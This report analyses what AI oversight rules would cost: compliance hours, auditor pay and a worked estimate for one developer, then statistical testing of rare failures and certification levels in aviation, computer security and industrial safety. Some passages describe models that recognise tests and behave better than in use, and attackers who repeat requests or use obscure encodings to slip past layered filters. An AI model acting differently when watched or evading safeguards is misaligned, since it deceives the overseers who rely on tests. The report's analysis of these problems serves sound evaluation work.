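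The fiscal analysis covered a version of the bill that required yearly independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators later removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They had no official estimate of what an audit would cost a developer. Illinois kept its audit requirement, but developers there won't receive invoices for audits until 2028 at the earliest.

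Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, asked several leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act as it stood in mid-2025 and estimate how many hours of work it would require of one frontier company. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

### Why neither set of hours is a measurement

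Rinehart had earlier tried the same method on the California and federal rules. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and asked how many hours complying with each rule would take.

| Hours per company, first year | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
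| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate costs. His table supports this only in part, since ChatGPT's first-year figures are partly or wholly below the official ones. The models' estimates for later years are more consistently above the official ones. For the risk assessment, they range from 40 to 240 hours a year, compared with 18 to 36 in the official estimate.

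Some independent evidence suggests they are right about later years. Behnke and colleagues assumed that costs after the first year would fall to between 15 and 30 percent of the initial cost. The University of California's health system, which had to estimate its own costs under a different California bill on automated decisions, expected $42 million in one-time costs and about $24 million in continuing costs, or 57 percent of the one-time amount.

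But the models, playing compliance officers, may well also have estimated hours for the whole job, while the economists counted only the work the rule added to what existing law already required. The economists wrote that the whole job would cost significantly more, so one set of figures could be several times the other and both could be right.

The economists based their estimates on conversations and their own judgement. The models generated plausible text, perhaps drawing on earlier estimates of the same kind, and their estimates for the risk assessment differed by a factor of more than six. None of these estimates came from observing a company comply with the rules. Measuring compliance costs would require time sheets from companies after a rule takes effect.

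Official estimates have been both too low and too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, the US federal auditor, examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Analysts can use the hour estimates from the American Enterprise Institute's exercise, but not its ten-year totals, which are too high. Rinehart puts the official estimate for risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. The official inputs are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine, which add up to between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion, so his totals are about nine times too high. His totals for Claude and Grok are too high by about the same factor, even if every business has to comply.

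### What an auditor's time costs

Stricter levels need people who understand both AI and auditing, and few people do. The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, gives some idea of what such people cost. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI is seeking $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, and had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. The full $13 million comes to about $464,000 per person per year, or $232 an hour for a 2,000-hour year.

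AVERI develops standards rather than carrying out audits, so this figure is the cost of employing specialists, not the price of an audit. It is still fairly close to the $290 an hour that Californian economists expected established cybersecurity auditors to charge. The California Department of Justice budgeted much less, at most $250,000 a year for each employee who will enforce SB 53. Auditors may become more expensive if demand for them grows because, as Kahn notes, the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers.

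For AAL-3 and AAL-4 there are no real prices, since no auditor can deliver them yet.

### A worked estimate for one large developer

The estimate below prices three levels for one large developer in a normal year, after it has set up its procedures. All the quantities are assumptions, and only some have any support in the published figures.

Every specialist, inside or outside the company, costs $300 an hour, or $600,000 a year, slightly above the rate for established cybersecurity auditors. The developer's staff spend 1,600 hours a year on reports, the highest figure the language models gave for later years under the RAISE Act.

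The yearly audit takes eight outside auditors half a year, and the developer's staff spend half as much time helping them. This audit falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The auditors use the developer's existing offices and run the five rounds of tests from the invented example above.

Under continuous oversight, which resembles AAL-3, 24 outsiders work inside the company all year with help from 12 of its staff. They use ten times as much computing. Secure rooms and monitoring equipment cost another $10 million a year. The baseline is the $1 million a year the developer already spends on outside tests.

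| $ million a year | Publication | Yearly audit | Continuous oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who write reports | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Outside auditors | 0 | 2.40 | 14.40 |
| Staff who help the auditors | 0 | 1.20 | 7.20 |
| Computing for tests | 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Secure rooms and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Less baseline | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| **Total cost** | **0.48** | **4.08** | **41.08** |
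| **Marginal cost** | **0.48** | **3.60** | **37.00** |

The marginal cost grows roughly tenfold at each step, but that ratio comes from the assumed numbers of people and machines. If continuous oversight only meant keeping the same eight auditors all year, with twice the help, twice the computing and no special rooms, the total would be $8.7 million. The last step would account for $4.6 million of that, which is still more than the $3.6 million for the step before it. Marginal cost therefore rises at the last step even on very low-cost assumptions, but whether it rises by about a quarter or tenfold depends on how many people continuous oversight takes.

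The added cost of moving from publication to a yearly audit is less certain. An Illinois audit might involve no tests of the model. If it took as long as a cybersecurity audit of a large Californian business (1,250 hours), it would cost $375,000 at $300 an hour. The audit would then add less cost than publication did, and nearly all of the rise in marginal cost would come at the last step. A legislator who votes for "an independent audit" could be voting for either of these, and one costs almost ten times as much as the other.

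Comparing the totals with a developer's revenue and spending shows whether they are large. A company at California's revenue threshold takes in $500 million a year, and the table also includes one that takes in $20 billion. The smallest training run that the federal proposal would have covered uses 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 69 million hours to complete it, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

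| Total cost as a share of | Publication | Yearly audit | Continuous oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million in revenue | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| $20 billion in revenue | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| One $140 million training run | 0.3% | 2.9% | 29% |

### Whether the largest firms would notice

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the costs of all three levels look negligible. Even continuous oversight costs only 0.2% of revenue. In its Federal Register notice, the bureau that proposed the federal reporting rule similarly described all the companies it expected to cover as well-resourced.

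Critics reply that such estimates leave out the most expensive items. Rinehart argues that direct compliance costs are only "the tip of the iceberg", because money and staff that go into compliance are not available for new products. The worked estimate also excludes launch delays and spending on stronger security, although a rule could require more security than developers have yet achieved. It excludes safeguards too, and a filter that adds 1 percent to a $5 billion computing bill would more than double the cost of continuous oversight.

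If every figure in the estimate were ten times too low, publication would occupy eight people full time and cost $4.8 million a year, or 0.02 percent of $20 billion. The largest firms would hardly notice that cost, so whether officials undercount the hours matters little in deciding whether to require them to publish. A yearly audit would cost $41 million, or 0.2 percent.

Continuous oversight would cost $411 million a year. That is about 2 percent of the larger company's revenue, enough for its managers to dispute the expense. For a developer with revenue just above California's $500 million threshold, it is 82 percent.

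## Working out how testing cost grows with the confidence demanded

The cost of continuous oversight depends on how many people it takes, which nobody knows yet. The cost of testing to show that a failure is rare is easier to work out, because probability theory gives the number of tests needed. Here, one unit of stringency is a tenfold cut in the highest failure rate a rule allows. A failure is any behaviour a tester can recognise as unacceptable, such as giving a user working instructions for a chemical weapon.

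### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester tries n requests drawn at random from those that users send. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, a run of 100 tests has a 37 percent chance of showing no failure at all, and a clean result proves little. The tester needs so many tests that a model at the limit would rarely get through them. If a is the accepted chance that it does, then

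(1 − p)ⁿ = a, which gives n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/a) / p.

For 95 percent confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is almost exactly 3. Showing that the failure rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p clean tests. Conversely, n clean tests put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies have to use it for side effects that did not appear in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The exact bound, 1 − a^(1/n), is a little lower for small samples, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* shows. After ten clean tests, it is 26 percent, while the rule of three gives 30 percent.

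The table shows the number of clean tests for each of five failure rates and their cost at $20 per test, the invented figure used earlier for one attempt at a task.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Cost | Tests at 99% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6,000 | 460 | $9,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60,000 | 4,600 | $92,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600,000 | 46,000 | $920,000 |
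| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $6 million | 460,000 | $9.2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $60 million | 4.6 million | $92 million |

Demonstrating a tenfold lower failure rate, p, takes ten times as many tests. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence takes only about half as many again, although it cuts a, the chance of passing a model whose failure rate is at the limit, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Reaching 99.9 percent confidence takes only 2.3 times as many tests as 95 percent. This is because the number of tests, n, is inversely proportional to p but grows only with the logarithm of 1/a.

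The cost of this kind of evidence therefore rises ever more steeply as the tolerated risk falls. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds $540,000, and the next tenfold cut adds $5.4 million. The marginal cost per unit of absolute risk removed rises even faster. It equals 3c/p², where c is the price of a test, so it grows a hundredfold whenever p falls tenfold.

These figures are minimums, because they assume every test passes. A model whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3/p tests without a failure, and a model at a tenth of the limit has a 74 percent chance. If the rule permits one failure, the developer needs about 4.7/p tests for the same confidence, and if it permits two, about 6.3/p. So a developer must either pay for more tests or build a model much safer than the rule requires.

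The table also leaves out the much lower failure rates that matter for a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million means 1,000 failures a day. Showing that the model fails less than once a year on average would take 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, three times the number of queries it answers in a year. Even at a tenth of a cent per test, that would cost $1.1 billion.

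Some limits on risk cannot be checked with this method. The AI Futures Project proposes capping existential risk at 1 percent a month. By the rule of three, a company would need 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe to show directly that it meets the cap. It would have to argue from indirect evidence instead, such as tests of the separate steps that a catastrophe would require.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

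Civil aviation faced these numbers long before anyone tested a language model. It commonly asks for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this rate still means about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many such systems, which raises the overall risk.

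In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but they thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

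AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so money limits their testing more than time does. Butler and Finelli also identified a case in which testing works. If a system handles only one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The feasibility of testing depends on how often the system acts compared with how cheaply a tester can simulate those occasions. A model that makes one important decision a month might be testable to a high standard if that decision can be simulated realistically at low cost.

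Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking how long a program will keep working. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. Before the observer can give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

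They also found diminishing returns when testers fix the faults they find. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers find and remove the frequent faults first. The remaining faults are rarer, so they take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The command and control result comes from one program and one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini report that they saw the same pattern consistently in their work. The pattern suggests that the cost of making software safer rises steeply, as does the cost of proving that it is safer.

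*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The best-known calculation comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

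Frequent harms are much easier to measure. About two months and 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough to show that the same fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles. AI developers can therefore partly avoid the need for long tests by counting minor failures and inferring the rate of severe ones. This works only if the ratio between the two is stable, and a new kind of model might change it.

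### Comparing two systems

A rule may ask whether one system is safer than another. A regulator might want evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, or that a safeguard reduces misuse. The number of tests then depends on the size of the difference, d. If both systems fail at a rate near p, each needs about

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

tests, where z₁ and z₂ are constants set by the accepted chances of a false alarm and of missing a real difference. The square arises because random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. With failure rates near 10 percent, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of a miss, a difference of two percentage points takes about 2,800 tests per model. A difference of one point takes about 11,100.

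The same rule makes small improvements in road safety nearly impossible to prove. Kalra and Paddock found that it would take 11 billion miles to show a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, and 215 billion to show one 5 percent below. The second improvement is a quarter the size of the first, so the square rule predicts 16 times as many miles. The actual ratio is 19, because the less improved cars have more deaths, which makes their count vary more.

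Developers who improve safety in many small steps will therefore find it hard to prove that any one step helped. A regulator who wants proof of improvement can save most of the cost by asking for proof that several steps together helped.

### Why a thousand AI tests may count for fewer

The formulas assume that tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the system behaves the same way in testing and in use and does not change after testing. Each assumption fits AI testing poorly, and the mismatch nearly always makes the true cost higher than the calculated one.

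Independence is the easiest condition to lose. The hypothetical round of tests priced earlier had 500 tasks with 20 attempts at each, for $200,000. If all 10,000 attempts were independent, seeing no failures would put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. But a model that handles a task correctly once may do so nearly every time. The round would then contain only about 500 independent tests, and the bound would be 6 in 1,000, twenty times weaker for the same money. Adding tasks would help more than adding attempts, but it costs more because someone has to write each task and decide what counts as a failure. If the same few people write all the tasks, they may also overlook the same kinds of failure.

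When tests are unrepresentative of real use, running more of them can lower the bound on the failure rate only so far. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of. Clean tests give no information about those requests, and in the worst case the model fails on all of them. After 300 clean tests, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 2 percent, with 1 percent from the ordinary requests and 1 percent from the untested kind. With 3,000 clean tests the total falls to 1.1 percent, and with three million, at a cost of $60 million, it is still about 1 percent.

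Attackers make the problem worse because they look for requests that make the model fail. Even if a request succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. In experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues found that the overall chance of a leak could be high even when no single query regularly caused one. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and such attackers would presumably need fewer attempts.

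A model may also recognise that someone is testing it and behave better than it would in use. OpenAI's training guidelines already ask developers to keep track of this. If a model recognises a share s of its tests and always behaves well in those, only n(1 − s) tests carry information about its behaviour in use. The cost of reaching a given bound then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s):

| Share of tests recognised | Multiple of the original cost | Cost of ruling out 1 in 10,000 |
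|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $600,000 |
| 50% | 2 | $1.2 million |
| 90% | 10 | $6 million |
| 99% | 100 | $60 million |
| 100% | No number is enough | – |

Even this table rests on the optimistic assumption that the recognised tests are a random selection. Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they have to stage the most dangerous situations, which are then probably easier to recognise than ordinary requests. The tests of the most dangerous behaviour may therefore be the least informative. The share of tests that a model recognises is also hard to measure, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios lower that share but make each test more expensive.

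The last assumption is that the tested model and the model in use are the same. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long new period without failures. A developer that releases five versions a year and must rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 for each would pay $30 million a year for testing, at $6 million per version. Evidence from the previous version can reduce this cost, but only if the change was small enough for that evidence to still apply.

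Restarting also creates a loophole. A model at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If its developer patches each failure without really lowering the failure rate and tries again, the model has better than even odds of passing within 14 tries. A regulator can close the loophole by halving the accepted chance of error at every new attempt, starting from 2.5 percent. The total chance of a lucky pass then never exceeds 5 percent, however often the developer tries. Each halving adds only 0.7/p tests to the number required for the previous attempt.

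These assumptions are weak, which limits the value of high statistical confidence. If a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a test set misses an important kind of use, raising the confidence level from 99 to 99.9 percent does little good, and the money would be better spent on testing more kinds of use.

### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

Without a mathematical proof, developers can still reduce the amount of testing they need by adding assumptions to the test results. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this by recording how close each test came to a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability and estimate it for every query in a test set.

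The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Each probability q becomes a score, −ln(−ln q). When the researchers plotted these scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that scored higher, the points for the worst queries lay roughly on a straight line. Extending the line estimates the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than the researchers tested.

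To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and used small sets of queries to forecast the worst cases in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes and models they tried for this task, 72 percent did. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

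This greatly reduces the number of queries, but it may not reduce the computing needed. Where the researchers could read a probability directly from the model, each query took a single pass. For the more realistic question of whether any answer contained useful instructions, they had to sample at least 100 answers per query. At 100 answers each, 900 queries take 90,000 answers, as many as answering each of the full 90,000 queries once. The researchers suggest dropping unpromising queries early to reduce the computing.

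The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. The researchers could check the line only over a roughly thousandfold range, far short of billions of queries. A forecast that is usually right within a factor of ten is a best estimate, so it cannot replace the 95 percent upper bound that a strict rule would require. A developer can still use it to learn that a failure is likely before any user finds it.

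### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can also concentrate on the requests most likely to cause failures. If dangerous requests make up a share w of real use and all failures occur among them, testers can show that the overall failure rate is below p by showing that the rate among dangerous requests is below p/w. This takes 3w/p tests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, ruling out an overall failure rate of 1 in a million takes 3,000 tests costing $60,000, instead of 3 million tests costing $60 million.

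Most practical safety tests of AI models rely on some version of this reasoning, which requires a good estimate of w and evidence that failures do not occur elsewhere. If a model might also cause serious harm while handling an ordinary request, such as tidying a company's files, the tester has to examine the other 999 in 1,000 requests too, which eliminates the saving.

Automated search looks for inputs that make a model fail. Jones and colleagues warn that it may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones because it looked at the wrong kind of input. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers can't infer a failure rate from a failed search unless they know how good the search was.

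### Counting what is already known

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief with new evidence, lets a regulator count what people knew before the tests. In the simplest version, earlier evidence is worth b clean tests, so the developer needs only 3/p − b new ones to rule out a failure rate of p. If an earlier model passed 2 million tests and the regulator counts each as half a test of its successor, b is 1 million. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million then takes 2 million new tests instead of 3 million, and costs $40 million instead of $60 million.

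The difficulty is justifying b. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an engineer wants even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only 1,000 hours. The engineer must in effect believe in those odds before testing, because the test adds almost nothing.

A good record with earlier products supports only modest confidence that the next one will be safe. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models, the chance that the sixth is safe is therefore about 86 percent. Even this figure assumes that the sixth model is like the first five, although developers build new models to do what earlier ones could not.

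### Layers that fail together

The largest apparent saving comes from stacking safeguards. Suppose a model has three layers of protection against dangerous requests: training to refuse, a filter on what users ask and a filter on what the model answers. If each layer misses 1 dangerous request in 100 and the layers fail independently, all three miss the same request with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. Showing that one layer misses fewer than 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests with no misses. A developer could therefore claim a rate of 1 in a million after 900 tests costing $18,000, whereas testing the whole system directly would cost $60 million.

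Now suppose that 1 dangerous request in 1,000 is written in an obscure code that none of the layers can read. Each layer still misses 1 dangerous request in 100 overall, and a tenth of those it misses are coded.

| | Independent layers | Layers with a common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each layer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Missed by all three | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures in 10 million dangerous requests | 10 | About 10,000 |

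The system is a thousand times less safe, yet measuring each layer's miss rate separately would give the same results in both cases. Better filters would barely help. Even if each layer missed only 2 requests in 1,000, including the coded ones, the system would still miss about 1 in 1,000.

Experience with conventional software suggests that shared weaknesses are normal. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence, in *Modelling software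 design diversity*, that several different versions can be expected to be more reliable than one.

AI safeguards may be less diverse than those programs, because developers sometimes build several filters from the same underlying model. Human reviewers or limits on what a model can physically reach are more likely to fail for different reasons.

A short test of the combined system can mislead too. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

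The direct remedy is to test all the layers at once, and the rule of three applies again. About 3,000 joint tests, costing $60,000, would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the coded requests. Those tests would probably miss a weakness shared by all the layers that affects 1 request in 100,000. The same chance of finding that weakness would require 300,000 tests and cost $6 million.

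## Reading the cost of graded certification in software and equipment

Testing becomes unaffordable when the required failure rate is very low, so several industries also certify how engineers design, document and review a product. Their standards come in levels, so an analyst can compare what different levels cost for similar products. The unit of stringency here is one level of the relevant standard. Of the three standards below, only the one for industrial safety equipment ties each level to a measured amount of risk.

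### Aircraft software

American and European aviation authorities accept DO-178C as the standard for software on civil aircraft. Engineers assign each piece of software a level according to what would happen if it failed. Each level has a list of objectives, which are tasks the supplier must complete and document.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | Code the tests must exercise |
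|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The number of objectives rises by 36 from Level D to Level C but by only 2 from Level B to Level A. That count understates the added cost of Level A, because most of what that level adds is more demanding coverage tests and independence, meaning that someone other than the author verifies the work.

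Suppose a program opens a valve depending on five conditions. Level C requires running the statement that opens the valve, which can take just one test. Level B needs two tests, one for each outcome. Level A needs at least six, to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Testing every combination of conditions would take 32. How much more testing Level A needs than Level B depends on how complicated the program's decisions are. Here it needs at least three times as many tests, but for a decision with a single condition both levels need the same two.

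This is one reason why practitioners disagree about cost. Their rules of thumb for the step from Level B to Level A range from a few percent of the software budget to a large part of it. The cost also depends on what the supplier already has. A supplier with independent reviewers and automated test tools pays for little more than the additional tests, while a newcomer has to pay for everything. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because suppliers rarely publish their accounts. Marginal cost probably rises at Level A for complex code, but nobody has shown by how much.

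A DO-178C level also doesn't correspond to a failure rate. The standard checks software against its requirements, which can be wrong. The flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft was doing what its designers had specified when it responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Computer security

The Common Criteria is an international standard for the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor writes down what the product's security features do, a laboratory checks those claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. The standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At a higher level, the laboratory checks the claims more thoroughly, but the product may have no more security features than one at a lower level. As *Design Dimensions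 for Software Certification* (2019) explains, an informal description of the design is enough at EAL2, while EAL7 requires a formal specification, written in mathematical language.

The main public study of what the levels cost comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) charts the ranges that laboratories reported for EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4, on scales that end at $350,000 and 25 months. An official of the American scheme gave figures from its laboratories that go higher:

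| | EAL2 | EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of evaluation | $100,000–170,000 | $300,000–750,000 |
| Duration | 4–6 months | 1–2 years |

Taking the midpoints, the cost rises from $135,000 at EAL2 to $525,000 at EAL4, which is nearly four times as much over two levels, or about twice as much per level. If a typical EAL4 evaluation cost only $350,000, where GAO's scale ends, the cost would rise by a factor of about 1.6 per level. Marginal cost rises in both cases, because the first two levels together cost $135,000 and the next two add between $215,000 and $390,000.

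These figures cover only part of the cost. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. Product development can take twice as long for EAL4 as for EAL2, according to *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007). GAO also found that vendors measure durations from the day they decide to seek a certificate, while laboratories measure them from the day they sign the contract. This difference may help explain why *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) gives only six to nine months for EAL4.

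Above EAL4 the cost seems to rise faster. EAL4 is roughly the highest level that a vendor can afford to reach with an existing product, because higher levels require specialised engineering from the start. A trade rule of thumb puts EAL6 at $1,000 per line of code, or $10 million for a program of 10,000 lines. That is about 19 times the midpoint for EAL4, but it includes the cost of designing and writing the program, so the two figures are not comparable. The standard suggests that EAL5 adds little cost for a developer who planned for it and already works rigorously. Some of the apparent jump is therefore the cost of redesigning a product that its developers had not planned to certify so strictly.

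### Who kept buying the higher levels

Most vendors chose the cheaper levels. Dale (2006), in *U.S. Common Criteria Evaluation & Validation Scheme (CCEVS) Update*, reported that the American scheme had completed 142 evaluations by August 2006, half of them at EAL2 and only 41 at EAL4 or above.

Governments then lowered their demands. In March 2010, the US National Security Agency concluded that it could not feasibly validate a strict profile (a list of requirements for a product type) for operating-system kernels on ordinary commercial hardware, because the hardware was too complex. It then stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above, according to *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2023). The countries that recognise each other's certificates had accepted them up to EAL4. The testing laboratory atsec (2012) described a plan to accept them only up to EAL2 unless the countries shared a profile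 for that type of product.

The United States has since dropped the levels and now holds every product of a given type to the same profile (Patel, 2026, *SoK*). Patel, a former evaluator at an American laboratory, notes that this makes products of the same type easier to compare but gives up graded depth of evaluation. The standard's 2022 edition keeps the levels, and much of the world still uses them.

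Slow evaluation was part of the problem. Daniel Kent of Cisco told Nextgov (2006) that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. In GAO's survey, 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought certified products complained that the listed versions were not the latest.

Smart cards, the main exception, account for 32 percent of all certificates, and 97 percent of them are certified at EAL4 or higher, according to *Chain of trust* (2024). A smart card has a small, stable design, and the manufacturer may sell millions of copies. If it sells 100 million, an evaluation that costs $1 million adds one cent to the price of each card. Vendors can also reuse parts of one evaluation for related products. More generally, *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) finds that certification is more likely at companies that have high profit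 margins and can serve sensitive government networks.

### Whether a higher level meant fewer flaws

Officials told GAO that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes, and one laboratory had found errors in the documentation of all 90 products it had examined. But instead of fixing a flawed feature, a vendor could remove it from the scope of the evaluation. GAO concluded that nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. The laboratories had data on flaws and fixes, but the scheme could not collect it because of their confidentiality agreements with vendors.

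In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected 5,356 active and archived certificates from public records and used software to match the certified products with known vulnerabilities. Products at higher levels did not have fewer vulnerabilities, but their vulnerabilities were somewhat less severe. The correlation between level and severity was −0.28, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 would mean that severity always falls as the level rises.

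This is weak evidence either way. Different levels cover different kinds of products, with many smart cards at the top, researchers look harder for flaws in some products than in others, and the matching of products to vulnerabilities was imperfect. Still, a buyer who paid four times as much for EAL4 as for EAL2 had no good evidence of receiving a safer product. High levels do not rule out serious flaws. Patel notes that researchers found ROCA, a weakness that let attackers work out private keys, in chips certified at high levels.

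### Industrial safety equipment

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, covers equipment such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) set numerical limits on failure, which the EALs do not. For equipment that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows between 1 failure in 10 uses and 1 in 100, SIL 2 allows between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and each further level is ten times stricter. Equipment that works continuously has hourly limits instead, also in steps of ten.

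A shut-off valve shows why designers prefer a second device to more testing. Suppose the valve develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year, and the operator tests it every T years and repairs any fault. A fault stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the chance that the valve fails when needed is about λT/2. If λ is 0.01 and the operator tests once a year, the chance is about 0.005, which meets SIL 2.

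If two valves sit in the same pipe and either can stop the flow, the protection fails only when both valves fail. If they fail independently, the chance of this is about (λT)²/3, or 3 in 100,000. In practice, some faults, such as corrosion or a lost power supply, affect both valves at once. The table assumes that these make up a tenth of all faults.

| Design | Chance of failure when needed | Level |
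|---|---|---|
| One valve, tested once a year | 5.0 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| One valve, tested ten times a year | 5.0 in 10,000 | SIL 3 |
| Two valves, tested once a year | 5.3 in 10,000 | SIL 3 |
| Three valves, tested once a year | 5.0 in 10,000 | SIL 3 |

Suppose a valve costs $20,000 and a test costs $5,000 in labour and lost production. Reaching SIL 3 by testing one valve nine more times a year costs an extra $45,000 annually. Adding a second valve instead costs $20,000 once, plus $5,000 a year to test it. Demonstrating the lower failure rate directly would also be expensive, since it takes ten times as many trials without a failure.

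Adding a third valve barely helps, because the shared faults remain. To reach SIL 4 with two valves, the designer would have to cut shared faults from 10 percent of all faults to about 1.4 percent, perhaps by using different designs from different manufacturers, with separate power supplies and cables. The second tenfold reduction therefore takes much more engineering than the first, which is fairly cheap. These prices and fault rates are invented, but the pattern is likely to appear wherever shared faults limit the benefit of redundancy.

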